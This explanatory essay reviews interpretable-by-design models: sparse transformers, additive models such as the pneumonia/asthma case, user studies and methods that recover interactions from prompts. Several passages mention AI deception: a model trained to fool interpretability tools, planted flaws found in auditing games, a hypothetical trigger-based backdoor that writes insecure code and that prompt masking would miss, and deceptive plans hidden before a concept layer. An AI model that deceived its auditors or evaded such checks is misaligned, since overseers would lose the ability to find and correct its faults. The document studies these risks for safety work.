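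Sparse models also need 100 to 1,000 times as much compute to train and to run as ordinary models of similar ability, partly because chips handle dense blocks of numbers much more efficiently than scattered ones. If the same ratio held at larger sizes, which no one has shown, a sparse model as capable as Steerling-8B would take between 7.6 × 10²⁴ and 7.6 × 10²⁵ operations to train, about as much as a frontier model. The researchers conclude that sparse models are unlikely ever to match frontier models. They propose building small sparse models to study, or using sparse models as interpretable stand-ins for ordinary models on narrow tasks that matter for safety.

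Circuits show what a weight does in one task, but the same weight may do something else in another. In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) therefore studied single weights across all kinds of text. They set one weight to zero, found where the model's predictions changed most, and had a language model write a short rule describing those places, such as "after a verb of speaking". To test the rule, they kept the weight only where the rule applied. If the rule is good, this restores most of the performance lost by removing the weight entirely, while keeping the weight only where the rule does not apply restores very little.

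In OpenAI's sparse model, 15% of the non-zero weights passed on text that had not been used to write the rules. The fairest comparison is between two models of the same design, one sparse and one dense, that another researcher, Drori, trained on simple stories. In the sparse model, 9.6% of the weights passed, compared with 1.5% in the dense one. Among the sparse models' most influential weights, about a quarter passed.

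Sparsity therefore helps a great deal, but most of the non-zero weights still have no short explanation. Even a rule that passes describes only when a weight matters, not what it contributes. Drori has warned that circuits from sparse models may be "interpretable yet unfaithful", meaning that the circuit may not work the way the full model does. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues acknowledge that freezing nodes at their averages is an imperfect test of faithfulness.

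### Fewer active neurons

Limiting connections is one of several ways to build a sparse model. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) lists it beside training methods that make features or attention sparse. *Sparse Transformer* (Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina, 2026) describes a way of limiting connections that takes little compute. Its five-layer model, trained on children's stories, has 8,192 neurons in the main part of each layer, but only the 8 most active can pass on a signal at each position.

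The team tested whether the neurons have clear meanings by having a language model describe what activates a neuron, then sort new examples using only that description. It sorted correctly 86.6% of the time for the sparse model and 60.5% for an ordinary model with the same loss, while guessing would give 50%. An ordinary model with as many neurons as the sparse one reached only 66.7%, so most of the gain came from the limit on activity rather than the extra width.

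Circuits were small here too. Given a story about a hungry boy who "went looking for something to", the model predicted "eat", and 11 neurons were enough to reproduce 95% of the probability it gave that word. In 14 of 15 other examples, 50 neurons or fewer were enough, and the median was 12.

Limiting the number of active neurons raised loss moderately. Across 35 models, loss was roughly proportional to M^(−0.038) × K^(−0.015), where M is the width of the layer and K is the number of neurons allowed to be active. Cutting K from 64 to 8 raises loss by about 3%, and making the layer 2.3 times wider cancels the increase. The sparse model that Korznikov and colleagues studied in detail was eight times as wide as the ordinary model with the same loss. They suggest that larger models could be built the same way, but their evidence comes from one small architecture and very simple text. Their design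 also leaves attention unrestricted, so words can still interact freely.

### Restricting every layer

A more direct way to limit interactions is to restrict what each layer can combine. In a bilinear layer, each output is a sum of products of two inputs, so the layer on its own has order 2. Researchers have used such layers because they can analyse the weights directly. But the next layer multiplies pairs of those outputs, which gives order 4, and the possible order doubles with each further layer, up to 4,096 after 12 layers.

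Even layers with no interactions at all can produce them when stacked. Kolmogorov–Arnold networks put a learned curve on every connection and only add at the nodes, so a single layer is a set of additive models whose curves a reviewer can plot. Two layers are enough to multiply, because

x₁x₂ = ((x₁ + x₂)² − (x₁ − x₂)²) / 4

The first layer adds and subtracts the inputs, and the second squares the results and combines them. Each curve can still be read on its own, but interactions are no longer limited after the first layer. The survey by Gao, Meng and colleagues cites a 2025 finding that, as the model or the number of inputs grows, these networks often take more computation, train less stably and perform worse than standard networks.

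## Do people find more faults in these models?

A readable model is safer only if people notice what is wrong with it. A reviewer might read a curve correctly but not realise that it is dangerous. A user might learn to predict a model's outputs but not notice when they are wrong, or might correct one output and leave the underlying fault in place. Experiments suggest that people read simple additive models fairly well, but evidence that this helps them catch errors is mixed. The best-known example of a visible fault in an additive model is a single medical case.

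### The asthma curve

In the mid-1990s, a large research project trained models to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit high-risk patients and treat the others at home. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) reports that neural networks were the most accurate, with an AUC of 0.86 on one dataset, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression. But a less accurate method that produced readable rules had learned that patients with asthma were less likely to die.

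The pattern in the data was real. Hospitals usually sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, and this worked so well that they died less often than other patients. A model that used the pattern to decide whom to send home would have denied these patients the care that kept them alive. The researchers knew several ways to correct the neural networks for asthma, such as retraining them without asthma patients. They still rejected the networks and chose logistic regression, because nobody could tell what similar patterns the networks had learned.

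Caruana and colleagues later trained a GA2M on one of the project's datasets, which had 14,199 patients. The model had 46 single-input terms and 10 pair surfaces, and its AUC was 0.858, slightly above a random forest's 0.846. One term showed asthma lowering the risk of death. Two others showed the same for chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain, and the original project had not recognised these two patterns as problems. The researchers suspected that patients with these conditions had also received earlier or more aggressive care.

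A doctor can repair such a model by setting the asthma term to zero, or by changing it so that asthma raises the predicted risk. Suppose the term subtracts 0.5 from a patient's log-odds, bringing the total to −2.5 and the predicted risk to 7.6%. Deleting the term raises the total to −2.0 and the risk to 11.9%. Every term averages zero over the training patients, so deleting this one changes neither their average log-odds nor the other terms.

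The repair may be incomplete, because asthma could also appear in a pair surface and correlated inputs such as wheezing could carry part of the same pattern. Removing asthma from the data before training could make this worse, since other inputs might then take over its effect where no one would think to look. In a talk, Caruana (2022) advised developers to keep suspect inputs in the model, let the model become as biased as it can, and then edit the terms.

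The case is good evidence that people can see this kind of fault in an additive model, but the researchers already knew about asthma from the earlier rules, so finding it again was not a blind test. The terms for lung disease and chest pain are better evidence that people can discover new faults, although the researchers had not confirmed that these terms were faulty. A single case also can't show how often reviewers find such problems or how many they miss.

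Ordinary accuracy tests would not have exposed the fault, because the test patients had received the same care as the training patients. Caruana points out that a model scores better on the test set if it learns the pattern. But a tester could have changed the neural network's asthma input from "no" to "yes" and seen the predicted risk fall. The network had only 46 inputs, so the tester could have checked every one this way. The case therefore doesn't show that finding the fault required a readable model.

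Larger models are harder to inspect completely. Caruana and colleagues also built a GA2M to predict which patients would return to hospital within 30 days. It had 4,456 terms, so they looked at only three patients and the six terms that raised each one's risk most. This helps a doctor understand a prediction, but it could easily miss a harmful term that affects few patients.

### Can people read the curves?

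In *An Evaluation of the Doctor-Interpretability of Generalized Additive Models with Interactions*, Hegselmann, Volkert and colleagues (2020) showed 12 doctors eight plots from a model that predicted deaths among intensive-care patients. Four plots had one input and four had two. Half the plots followed medical knowledge and half contradicted it. After a ten-minute training video, the doctors judged yes/no statements about the plots and got 83% of 360 answers right, where guessing would give 50%. They typically felt certain that they understood the plots.

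The doctors could read the plots, but they disagreed about which ones went against medical knowledge and should be left out of the model. Removing a fault depends on that judgement. Participants had more trouble with complicated shapes, weak effects and outliers. The study had no comparison group using another kind of model.

Data scientists have also struggled with these plots. *Interpreting Interpretability*, a study that observed 11 data scientists and surveyed 197 about two tools (InterpretML's additive models and SHAP), found that they trusted the tools too much and that few could accurately describe the plots. The doctors may have done better because they had just been trained and answered specific questions about one plot at a time. Interactions seem especially difficult. *FINCH* (2025) tested a tool for displaying them in black-box models and found that even people with a lot of machine-learning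 experience had the most trouble with the display of interaction effects.

How the developer fits the model also affects what a reviewer sees. In *How Interpretable and Trustworthy are GAMs?*, Chang, Tan and colleagues (2020) found that models using only a few inputs could miss patterns in the data and be unfair to rare groups. If the pneumonia model's developers had left out asthma to keep the model small, reviewers would have had no asthma curve to question.

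### Are the shapes too irregular to check?

Koike argues that practitioners can plot a pairwise function and still be unable to compare it with what experts know, because the surfaces that EBMs and similar models learn often have irregular contours and sharp local changes. On the Titanic data, Koike cut the number of pairs in an EBM to half the number of inputs and still found the model hard to understand as a whole. The single-input curves for age and fare were irregular too.

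Koike's remedy is BAM, which uses fewer components and simpler shapes but loses some accuracy. In the three-component Titanic model, one smooth hill raises the predicted chance of survival for women in first class. A reviewer can easily compare that with accounts of who boarded the lifeboats first.

*FlagGAM* (Zhao and Welsch, 2026) replaces curves with threshold rules. For yes/no outcomes, each numerical input gets at most one low cutoff and one high cutoff. In liver disease data, one rule flags patients whose bilirubin is at least 5.94 mg/dL. Of these patients, 58% had the most advanced stage of the disease, compared with 35% overall. The rules make the model somewhat less accurate. On German credit data, its AUC was 0.775, compared with 0.792 for an EBM without pairs and 0.815 for XGBoost.

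Other researchers are happier with flexible shapes. *Rethinking GA2Ms* (2026) reports that its curves and surfaces on four datasets show trends that make sense. But its designers were judging their own plots, as Koike was with BAM. Koike did not test whether other people find more faults when the shapes are simple.

Simplifying the shapes could even hide faults. In the pneumonia model, an odd-looking curve for heart rate led Caruana and colleagues to a problem in the data. No patient had a recorded rate between 40 and 120, and 91% had a recorded rate of 0, which meant that nobody had measured it or that staff had assumed it was normal. The curve for age had small jumps at 67 and 86. The researchers suggested that the first might reflect retirement and changes in insurance, and the second a difference in how doctors treat the very old, although the second could also be an artefact. A smoother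 additive model of the same data missed some of this detail. BAM's smooth, hill-shaped curves would probably blur such jumps too, so a reviewer looking for traces of past treatment decisions might prefer the irregular curve.

### Do users notice wrong predictions?

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports four online experiments with 3,800 people in total. Participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a linear model, the simplest kind of additive model. In the first experiment, some saw the model's weights and others saw only its predictions, and the model used either two inputs or eight. Everyone saw the same apartments and predictions, so any difference in behaviour came from how the experimenters presented the model.

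People who saw the weights of the two-input model were best at guessing what it would predict. But they did not follow their model's predictions more closely than people who saw the eight-input model as a black box, even though doing so would have made their own estimates more accurate.

The experimenters also included an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model added $350,000 for each bathroom, whatever the number of bedrooms, so its price was far too high. The error comes from a missing interaction, since a third bathroom is probably worth much less in a one-bedroom apartment. Seeing the model's weights, including the $350,000 per bathroom, made people worse at correcting this error than people who did not see them.

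The result held when the experimenters scaled prices down to typical American levels. In the third experiment, participants estimated every price before they saw the model, and the difference disappeared. In the fourth, participants did not estimate prices beforehand and the difference returned, except among people warned that the apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. The difference probably arose because the weights distracted people from the apartment itself. Developers could reduce the problem by flagging unusual cases or asking users for their own estimate first.

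These participants were members of the public judging individual cases. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues had seen from the same weights that the model valued bathrooms too highly, and designed an apartment to expose the fault. Their experience suggests that a readable model may help an expert who reviews the whole model before use more than it helps a user who checks predictions one at a time.

In a more recent experiment, *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency*, Bohlen, Kruschel and colleagues (2025) asked 280 people to predict hourly bicycle rentals, with or without seeing the curves of a six-input GAM. The curves did not significantly change how often people chose to use the model or how accurate their predictions were. Letting people adjust the model's predictions made them significantly more willing to use it. The experiment measured reliance and overall accuracy, so it doesn't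 show whether the curves helped anyone spot a fault. The model may well have had one, since without pairs it had to fit the same daily pattern to working days and weekends.

### Concepts as decision support

Concept bottlenecks offer users something more concrete to check, such as whether a bird really has a striped chest. Bogani, Debole and colleagues (2026), in *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?*, tested this with 705 people. In one study, 363 participants classified emails as legitimate or fraudulent. In the other, 342 participants told apart two species of sparrow. Each person judged ten items, and the model was wrong about two of them. The experimenters randomly assigned people to one of four kinds of help, with these results:

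| Help from the model | Accuracy on emails | Accuracy on birds |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76% | 73% |
| Predicted class | 81% | 79% |
| Predicted class and concepts | 83% | 82% |
| Predicted class and editable concepts | 83% | 83% |

People who saw the concepts did significantly better than people with no help, but not significantly better overall than people who saw only the predicted class. Most of the gain may therefore come from seeing a prediction.

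Seeing concepts may have helped people resist the model's mistakes. On emails the model misclassified, people who saw fixed concepts were right 68% of the time, compared with 55% for those who saw only the class. The difference was barely significant (p = 0.047), and the bird study found no significant difference of this kind.

Editing the concepts may also have helped with the birds. People were right on 88% of the items where they changed at least one concept and on 79% of the others. About a third of the people who could edit concepts never did. Without them, the group's accuracy rises to 86%, significantly above the 79% for people who saw only the class. However, people who choose to edit may already be more careful, and leaving out the rest undoes the random assignment. Bogani and colleagues argue that greater care is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because the same exclusion made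 no difference in the email study.

Participants changed wrong concepts more often than correct ones. They changed 33% of the wrong concepts and 5% of the correct ones for birds, and 22% and 9% for emails. But they left most wrong concepts unchanged, even though the experiment made checking easy. Each item had only six concepts, and the experimenters picked bird photographs in which every concept was clearly visible.

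### The labour of correction

Bogani and colleagues limited the model to six concepts to reduce the mental load. The usual bird model has 112 concepts. At five seconds per concept, a person would need more than nine minutes to check a single photograph.

Chen and colleagues try to reduce this work with an ordered list, which ranks concepts by how much they reveal about the class, minus how much they overlap with concepts already listed. After "red breast", for example, "red chest" adds almost nothing, so the next concept might be the shape of the beak. But if each doubling of the list reduces the need for further checks as little as it did in their bird data, their theorem implies that twice as many concepts would require about 93% more checks, which is hardly better than checking them all.

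Chen and colleagues describe other proposals. Sparse CBMs use only a few concepts for each image, and these vary between images. Causal and stochastic CBMs learn how concepts depend on one another, so that one correction can update several related concepts. This saves work when the correction is right, but a mistaken one could spread the same way.

The workload would be much greater for a language model. Steerling-8B uses up to 32 labelled concepts for every token, so an answer of 500 tokens could involve 16,000 labelled activations. An auditor could not check them all by hand and would need some way to choose which to examine.

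None of these experiments compares auditors of an interpretable-by-design language model with auditors of an ordinary one. Madsen and colleagues tested whether Steerling-8B's concept names fit and whether steering works, but neither test is evidence that auditors would find more of its faults.

*Pando* (2026) describes a method that could help with such a comparison. It trains language models to follow a planted decision rule, so there is a known right answer for an evaluator to find. Some models also learn to explain the rule truthfully, some learn to describe an unrelated rule, and others give no explanation. It then measures how much a tool that looks inside the model improves predictions of its answers to new inputs, beyond what questioning the model already reveals. This control is important because an auditor doesn't need to look inside a model that states its rule when asked. A fair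 test of a model like Steerling-8B would need the same control, and an ordinary model of similar ability with the same planted faults.

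## Can developers get the same oversight without restricting the model?

If auditors could recover the interactions inside an ordinary model after training, developers would not have to give up any capability. Researchers can now do a version of this for language models, one prompt at a time, and they often find that a short list of interactions accounts for most of what a model does with a prompt. But the list covers only versions of that prompt with some words hidden, so it doesn't rule out any behavior on other text.

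### Recovering interactions by hiding words

Take a prompt of n words and one number to explain, such as the score for "positive review" or, for longer answers, how likely the model is to give its original answer. Hiding different sets of words and rerunning the model produces up to 2ⁿ scores. A Fourier expansion writes these scores as a sum with one term for every set of words k:

f(m) = Σ F(k) × (−1)^(number of words in k that are visible under mask m)

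Each term adds or subtracts F(k), depending on whether an even or odd number of its words are visible. This is the functional ANOVA decomposition for inputs that are each visible half the time.

Older methods estimate every interaction up to a chosen order, and a 1,000-word prompt has about 8 trillion sets of five words. Kang, Butler and colleagues (2025), in *SPEX*, avoid this by assuming that only a few terms are large. Their method works roughly as follows:

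1. Choose the masks so that the queries sort all the terms into 256 groups and reveal the sum of each group. If few terms are large, many groups contain only one of them.
2. Repeat the queries with certain words switched from visible to hidden or the reverse. A term changes sign if an odd number of its words switched, so each repetition answers a yes/no question about which words the term contains.
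3. Use an error-correcting code to work out the set of words from these answers, even if some are wrong.
4. Do this for three random groupings. Subtracting a term found in one grouping from the other two leaves more groups with a single large term, so the search can continue.

Ten yes/no answers can pick out one word among 1,000. SPEX uses about five times as many to identify sets of up to five words, for a total of roughly 38,000 queries on a 1,000-word prompt.

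Kang and colleagues tested SPEX on film reviews and two question-answering datasets, using small language models. On long inputs, SPEX predicted the models' scores when parts of the input were randomly masked up to 20% better than methods that give each word a single number. For one question with 128 sentences of background text, the strongest three-way interaction it found was among the three sentences people had marked as necessary for the answer.

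The researchers also used SPEX to investigate an error. In an altered trolley problem, the trolley is heading away from the five people on the track, so there is no reason to pull the lever. GPT-4o mini still rejected the statement "You should not pull the lever" 92.1% of the time. SHAP attributed the error mainly to the two occurrences of "trolley". SPEX showed that these two words, together with "pulling" and "lever", pushed the model towards the wrong answer, which suggests that the model was reacting to the familiar version of the puzzle. This diagnosis is more useful than SHAP's, but the researchers already knew about the error. They also warn that reading interactions by hand can be slow.

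### A tenth of the queries

Butler, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) found in *ProxySPEX* that when a set of words has a large term, smaller sets of the same words usually do too, which reduces the computation needed for the search. In two tasks, dropping one word from a set with one of the largest terms left another such set more than 80% of the time.

Boosted decision trees learn such patterns well. ProxySPEX hides random sets of words, fits trees that predict the model's score from which words are visible, and converts the trees into Fourier terms. A tree that checks at most five words on any path can't contain an interaction among more than five words. ProxySPEX therefore builds a low-order model of how an unrestricted model handles one prompt.

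ProxySPEX matched SPEX's accuracy with about a tenth of the queries, although total time fell only three- to fivefold in the two cases Butler and colleagues timed. About 200 terms were enough to keep nearly all of the trees' accuracy on film reviews and image captions. Across four datasets, ProxySPEX predicted the models' scores about 15% to 25% better than single-word explanations did.

### How few interactions are enough?

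Three papers from 2026 use a related decomposition into AND interactions, which take effect when all their words are visible, and OR interactions, which take effect when at least one is. *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* (Qin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites a theorem that the full list of interactions reproduces the model's score under every mask. The theorem holds for any function, so it doesn't show anything specific to language models, but the paper also found in experiments that the strongest 3% to 5% of interactions came close to reproducing all the scores.

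In *Cross-LLM Consistency in Inference*, Lou, Yan and colleagues (2026) chose ten words from each prompt. Ten words allow about 2,000 interactions, but they typically found 50 to 150. When they compared pairs of models, the interactions that both models shared were stronger and mostly involved few words. Those found in only one model involved more words and largely cancelled one another out. Among the more advanced models, shared interactions supplied 61% to 77% of the score. The comparison somewhat favours agreement, because they analysed a next word that both models rated highly. It also covers only one predicted word at a time and no frontier models.

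In *Reconciling Contradictory Views on the Effectiveness of SFT in LLMs*, Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) tracked interactions while fine-tuning models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. The interactions that lasted were mostly low-order and tended to appear in other models too. After roughly the first 1,000 steps, further training mainly added high-order interactions that cancelled each other out, while the gap between training and test performance widened.

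These results could support either restricting a model's interactions or leaving them unrestricted. If low-order interactions account for most of the model's performance and high-order ones are mostly noise, developers might be able to forbid the high-order ones without losing much performance. But if a few thousand queries can recover the important interactions from an ordinary model, auditors may not need developers to forbid any interactions.

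The argument that a restriction would sacrifice little performance has a gap, because each list of interactions describes a single prompt. A model can need only low-order interactions for every prompt, while which interactions it uses still depends on a combination of many words. Qin and colleagues' main experiment suggests that this happens. They gave 50 open models the same multiple-choice questions in formats that differed only in details such as capital letters. In one example, the joint effect of "NOT", "lay", "eggs" and "dogs" went from 0.52 to −0.06. When a model's answer changed, about half of the strong interactions reversed their sign. Even when the answer stayed the same, 60% to 80% of the strong interactions were unstable in the cases the researchers examined closely.

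If the format changes the joint effect of four words, those words interact with the format. Qin and colleagues hold the format fixed, so their method doesn't count that larger interaction, and the interaction orders they report are too low for the prompt as a whole.

Some of the instability may come from the measure itself. Calculating the AND effect of eight words involves adding and subtracting 256 scores, so independent random variations in those scores would produce variations 16 times as large in the result. Kang and colleagues chose the Fourier expansion partly to avoid this problem. The same amplification could help explain why high-order interactions were the least stable in Qin and colleagues' tests. Qin and colleagues suggest training models to rely more on stable low-order interactions, which would directly test whether models can be restricted without much loss of performance.

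### What one prompt can't rule out

Masks can only hide words that are already in a prompt. Suppose a model writes insecure code whenever a prompt mentions a certain company. An auditor could try every possible mask on a prompt that doesn't mention the company and never see the fault.

Random masks can miss a fault even when the trigger is in the prompt. If the fault needs 20 particular words, only about one mask in a million leaves all 20 visible, so 30,000 random masks have about a 3% chance of including such a mask. The usual accuracy score averages over masks, so a list of interactions that omitted the fault could score almost perfectly and still be wrong about the original prompt.

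Auditors can repeat the process on many prompts. If they examine 3,000 randomly chosen prompts without finding the fault, and would have recognised it wherever it occurred, they can be 95% confident that it affects fewer than about one prompt in 1,000. At 2,000 queries per prompt, this takes 6 million queries. The result is useful evidence about ordinary use, but it doesn't rule out a fault triggered by a rare phrase that an attacker has chosen.

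A limit built into the architecture applies to every input, including those nobody has tested. Restricted models for tabular data have this advantage now, but it is still mostly hypothetical for text because no language model in general use, including Steerling-8B, has such a limit.

### A black box plus explanations

Researchers can compare the two approaches directly on tabular data. Selbæk and Hammer (2026) reasoned in *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* that an explanation of how a model uses its inputs should be good enough to rebuild the model's predictions. They turned each explanation into one curve per input, added up the curves and tested their sum on new cases.

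One of their methods, partial dependence, sets an input to the same value in every row of the data, averages the model's predictions, and repeats this for other values to draw a curve. For SHAP, they averaged the scores of cases with similar input values. The study used 13 real datasets and four kinds of black box: random forests, gradient boosting, neural networks and support vector machines. The table gives the AUC on the yes/no tasks:

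| Predictor | AUC |
|---|---|
| Black boxes (average of four kinds) | 0.917 |
| Additive model fitted directly to the data | 0.900 |
| Sum of SHAP curves | 0.895 |
| Sum of partial dependence curves | 0.890 |
| Linear model | 0.883 |
| Sum of LIME curves | 0.845 |

Selbæk and Hammer conclude that an accurate black box with explanations performs well, because the user keeps the accuracy and the explanations convey almost as much about the task as the additive model does. They say their results are some evidence against Rudin's advice to use interpretable models for high-stakes decisions. But they don't consider the debate settled, because the answer also depends on whether people can audit and contest decisions.

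How closely the curves match the black box matters more to an auditor. The SHAP curves reproduced about 80% of the variation in its predictions. The other 20% still affects decisions, so a reviewer who approves the curves has approved a somewhat different model from the one in use. An additive model has no such gap. Developers can also change an additive model by deleting one of its terms, but they can't change a neural network by editing curves drawn from it.

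Explanations can also get much worse when inputs are correlated. In artificial data with a correlation of 0.85 between inputs, partial dependence curves reproduced about 90% of the variation for the two tree-based models but only 54% for a neural network. Selbæk and Hammer suggest that the method evaluates the network on input combinations that almost never occur, where its outputs can be extreme. They also left out one real dataset because partial dependence failed so badly on one model that the failure dominated the averages. Leaving it out is reasonable for comparing typical performance, but it makes explanations look more reliable than they are.

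The accuracy comparison could be unfair to either side. The additive model had no pairwise terms, and adding them might have closed some of the gap. The black-box figure of 0.917 is an average over four kinds of model, so a developer who picked the best one for each task would probably do better.

### Build readable models, or learn to read capable ones?

Rudin argued that readable models are often just as accurate as black boxes. She also argued that any explanation simpler than the black box must be wrong somewhere, because one that matched it in every case would be a complete model in its own right. Selbæk and Hammer's missing 20% is an example. Guide Labs also prefers readable models and argues that developers should build interpretability into language models from the start. The main reply is that Rudin's best examples use tables with meaningful inputs, which text lacks, and that Steerling-8B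 is readable only from its concept layer onward.

Another argument for building readable models is that designing an understandable system should be easier than working out how a finished one operates. Researchers who understood a trained network well enough to make it safe would probably also know enough to build a more readable one. However, nobody yet knows how to build a capable language model from parts they understand, and auditing a model may require much less understanding than building one. For example, a reviewer might find signs that a model is deceiving users without knowing how it does arithmetic.

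Some alignment researchers hope developers can train ordinary networks to be more transparent with little or no loss of performance or efficiency. Networks often perform well under constraints, and many different models can be about equally accurate on the same task. The evidence from language models is mixed. Limiting the number of active neurons barely reduced a small model's performance, but removing nearly all connections made models far more expensive to train and run.

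Training for transparency can also backfire. Chris Olah, a pioneer of research into the internal workings of neural networks, warned with colleagues that a model trained to look right in an interpretability tool may learn to mislead the tool's users. Evan Hubinger quotes the warning in his 2019 account of Olah's thinking, *Chris Olah’s views on AGI safety*. Training can't change an architectural limit, so such a limit avoids this particular risk, but leakage in concept models shows that information can still get around a limit.

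According to Hubinger, Olah hoped that interpretability would let developers audit a model before release and start again if they found a problem. Olah's team practised with an auditing game, in which one researcher secretly alters a network, for instance so that it labels pictures containing both dogs and cats as rifles. Another researcher must then find the change without seeing the errors it causes. Olah also hoped that understanding why models work would let developers improve them by deliberate design.

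Restricting a model's capacity could make it harder to read, if Olah is right about how readability changes with capability. He thought very simple models are easy to read, somewhat larger ones are confusing because they lack the capacity to represent concepts cleanly, and more powerful ones become clearer again until they reach roughly human ability. Beyond that, he expected their concepts to become alien to people. His evidence was limited, including a comparison of two image networks, but research on superposition also suggests that limited capacity can make models harder to read.

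However, limiting interactions is different from limiting capacity. A developer can restrict which inputs combine and still give each component plenty of capacity, as a NAM does by using a separate network for each input.

In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei argues for studying the most capable models as they are. He wants the equivalent of a brain scan that could reveal whether a model tends to deceive or seek power, and how people could bypass its safeguards. Anthropic aimed to detect most model problems reliably by 2027. As evidence of progress, Amodei describes an exercise in which one team planted a flaw in a model and several other teams found it, some with the help of interpretability tools.

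That exercise shows that the tools can help, but not how often they would find a flaw that nobody had planted. Anthropic had found more than 30 million features in a medium-sized model, but Amodei acknowledged that even a small model might contain a billion or more concepts. He described the field as a race between interpretability and the growing intelligence of models. Anthropic sells unrestricted models, so it has a commercial interest in this approach, just as Guide Labs has in the alternative.

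Some interpretability researchers now doubt that either internal or external tests will reliably detect deception in systems far more capable than people. The tools for reading a network make errors, and researchers usually have no known right answer to check the results against. Proving that a network has no mechanism for deception is especially hard, because a reviewer who finds no such mechanism may have missed one. These researchers still see interpretability as useful alongside other safeguards, such as monitoring a model's written reasoning, since different methods may miss different problems.

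Built-in limits could add to such a combination. They address the problem of proving a negative better than the other methods, but only for the part of the computation they cover. In Steerling-8B, for example, a deceptive plan could still form in the layers before the concept layer.

### Who would accept the cost?

Lenders, insurers and hospitals have reasons to choose a less accurate model. Amodei notes that the law requires explanations for mortgage decisions, which keeps opaque models out of some uses. The loss of accuracy can also be small, as it was for EBMs on the credit datasets. The pneumonia researchers accepted a much larger loss when they rejected their neural networks.

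Insurers have to base decisions about fault on permitted facts, such as whether a driver ran a red light, and not on the driver's sex or nationality. Kenny and Shah (2024), in *Regulation of Language Models With Interpretability*, built a model to do this for a global insurance company. The model scores eight concepts in a description of a car accident and uses the scores to classify the insured driver as liable, partly liable or not liable. An expert fixed the direction of each concept's effect, so evidence that the insured driver was at fault can only raise the score for "liable".

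The restriction lowered accuracy from 68.7% to 60.8% on the insurance data and from 84.2% to 77.4% on a public dataset of beer reviews, an average loss of 7.3 percentage points. Much of the loss seems to come from encoding each sentence separately, which limits interactions between sentences. When Kenny and Shah let the model combine information from the whole description first, accuracy on the insurance data rose to 66.3%, but the share of sentences for which it ranked the right concept highest fell from 45.9% to 19.8%.

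The more restricted version would be easier to audit, but it doesn't prove the model uses only permitted facts. The concepts are broad judgements such as "the insured vehicle is liable", and a score for such a judgement could easily carry information about a driver's nationality. An insurer would get stronger evidence from narrower concepts, such as running a red light, but would have to pay people to label many more concepts.

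Companies that build general-purpose AI have weaker incentives to restrict their models. A developer that does so takes on all the drawbacks, while others get much of the safety benefit. The drawbacks also look larger than for a credit model, and they are less certain. In Hubinger's account, Olah said that machine-learning researchers build careers mainly by setting records on benchmarks. Olah hoped to change this, partly by founding a journal that would publish and reward work on understanding models.

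Amodei sees some commercial pressure in the other direction, because customers in certain industries will pay for models that can explain their decisions. He also argues that if the United States and China reached powerful AI at the same time, competition would make it essentially impossible to slow down for safety. That competition would also discourage developers from adopting a restriction that put them at a disadvantage.

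Regulation could change these incentives by holding every competitor to the same restriction. For now, Amodei opposes requiring companies to scan their models, because it isn't clear what such a law should require. He prefers rules that make them disclose their safety practices. A limit on interactions would be easier to define and inspect, since it can be checked from a model's design. A regulator could reasonably require one for credit scoring, where additive models already perform well, but no existing competitive language model would meet an equivalent rule.
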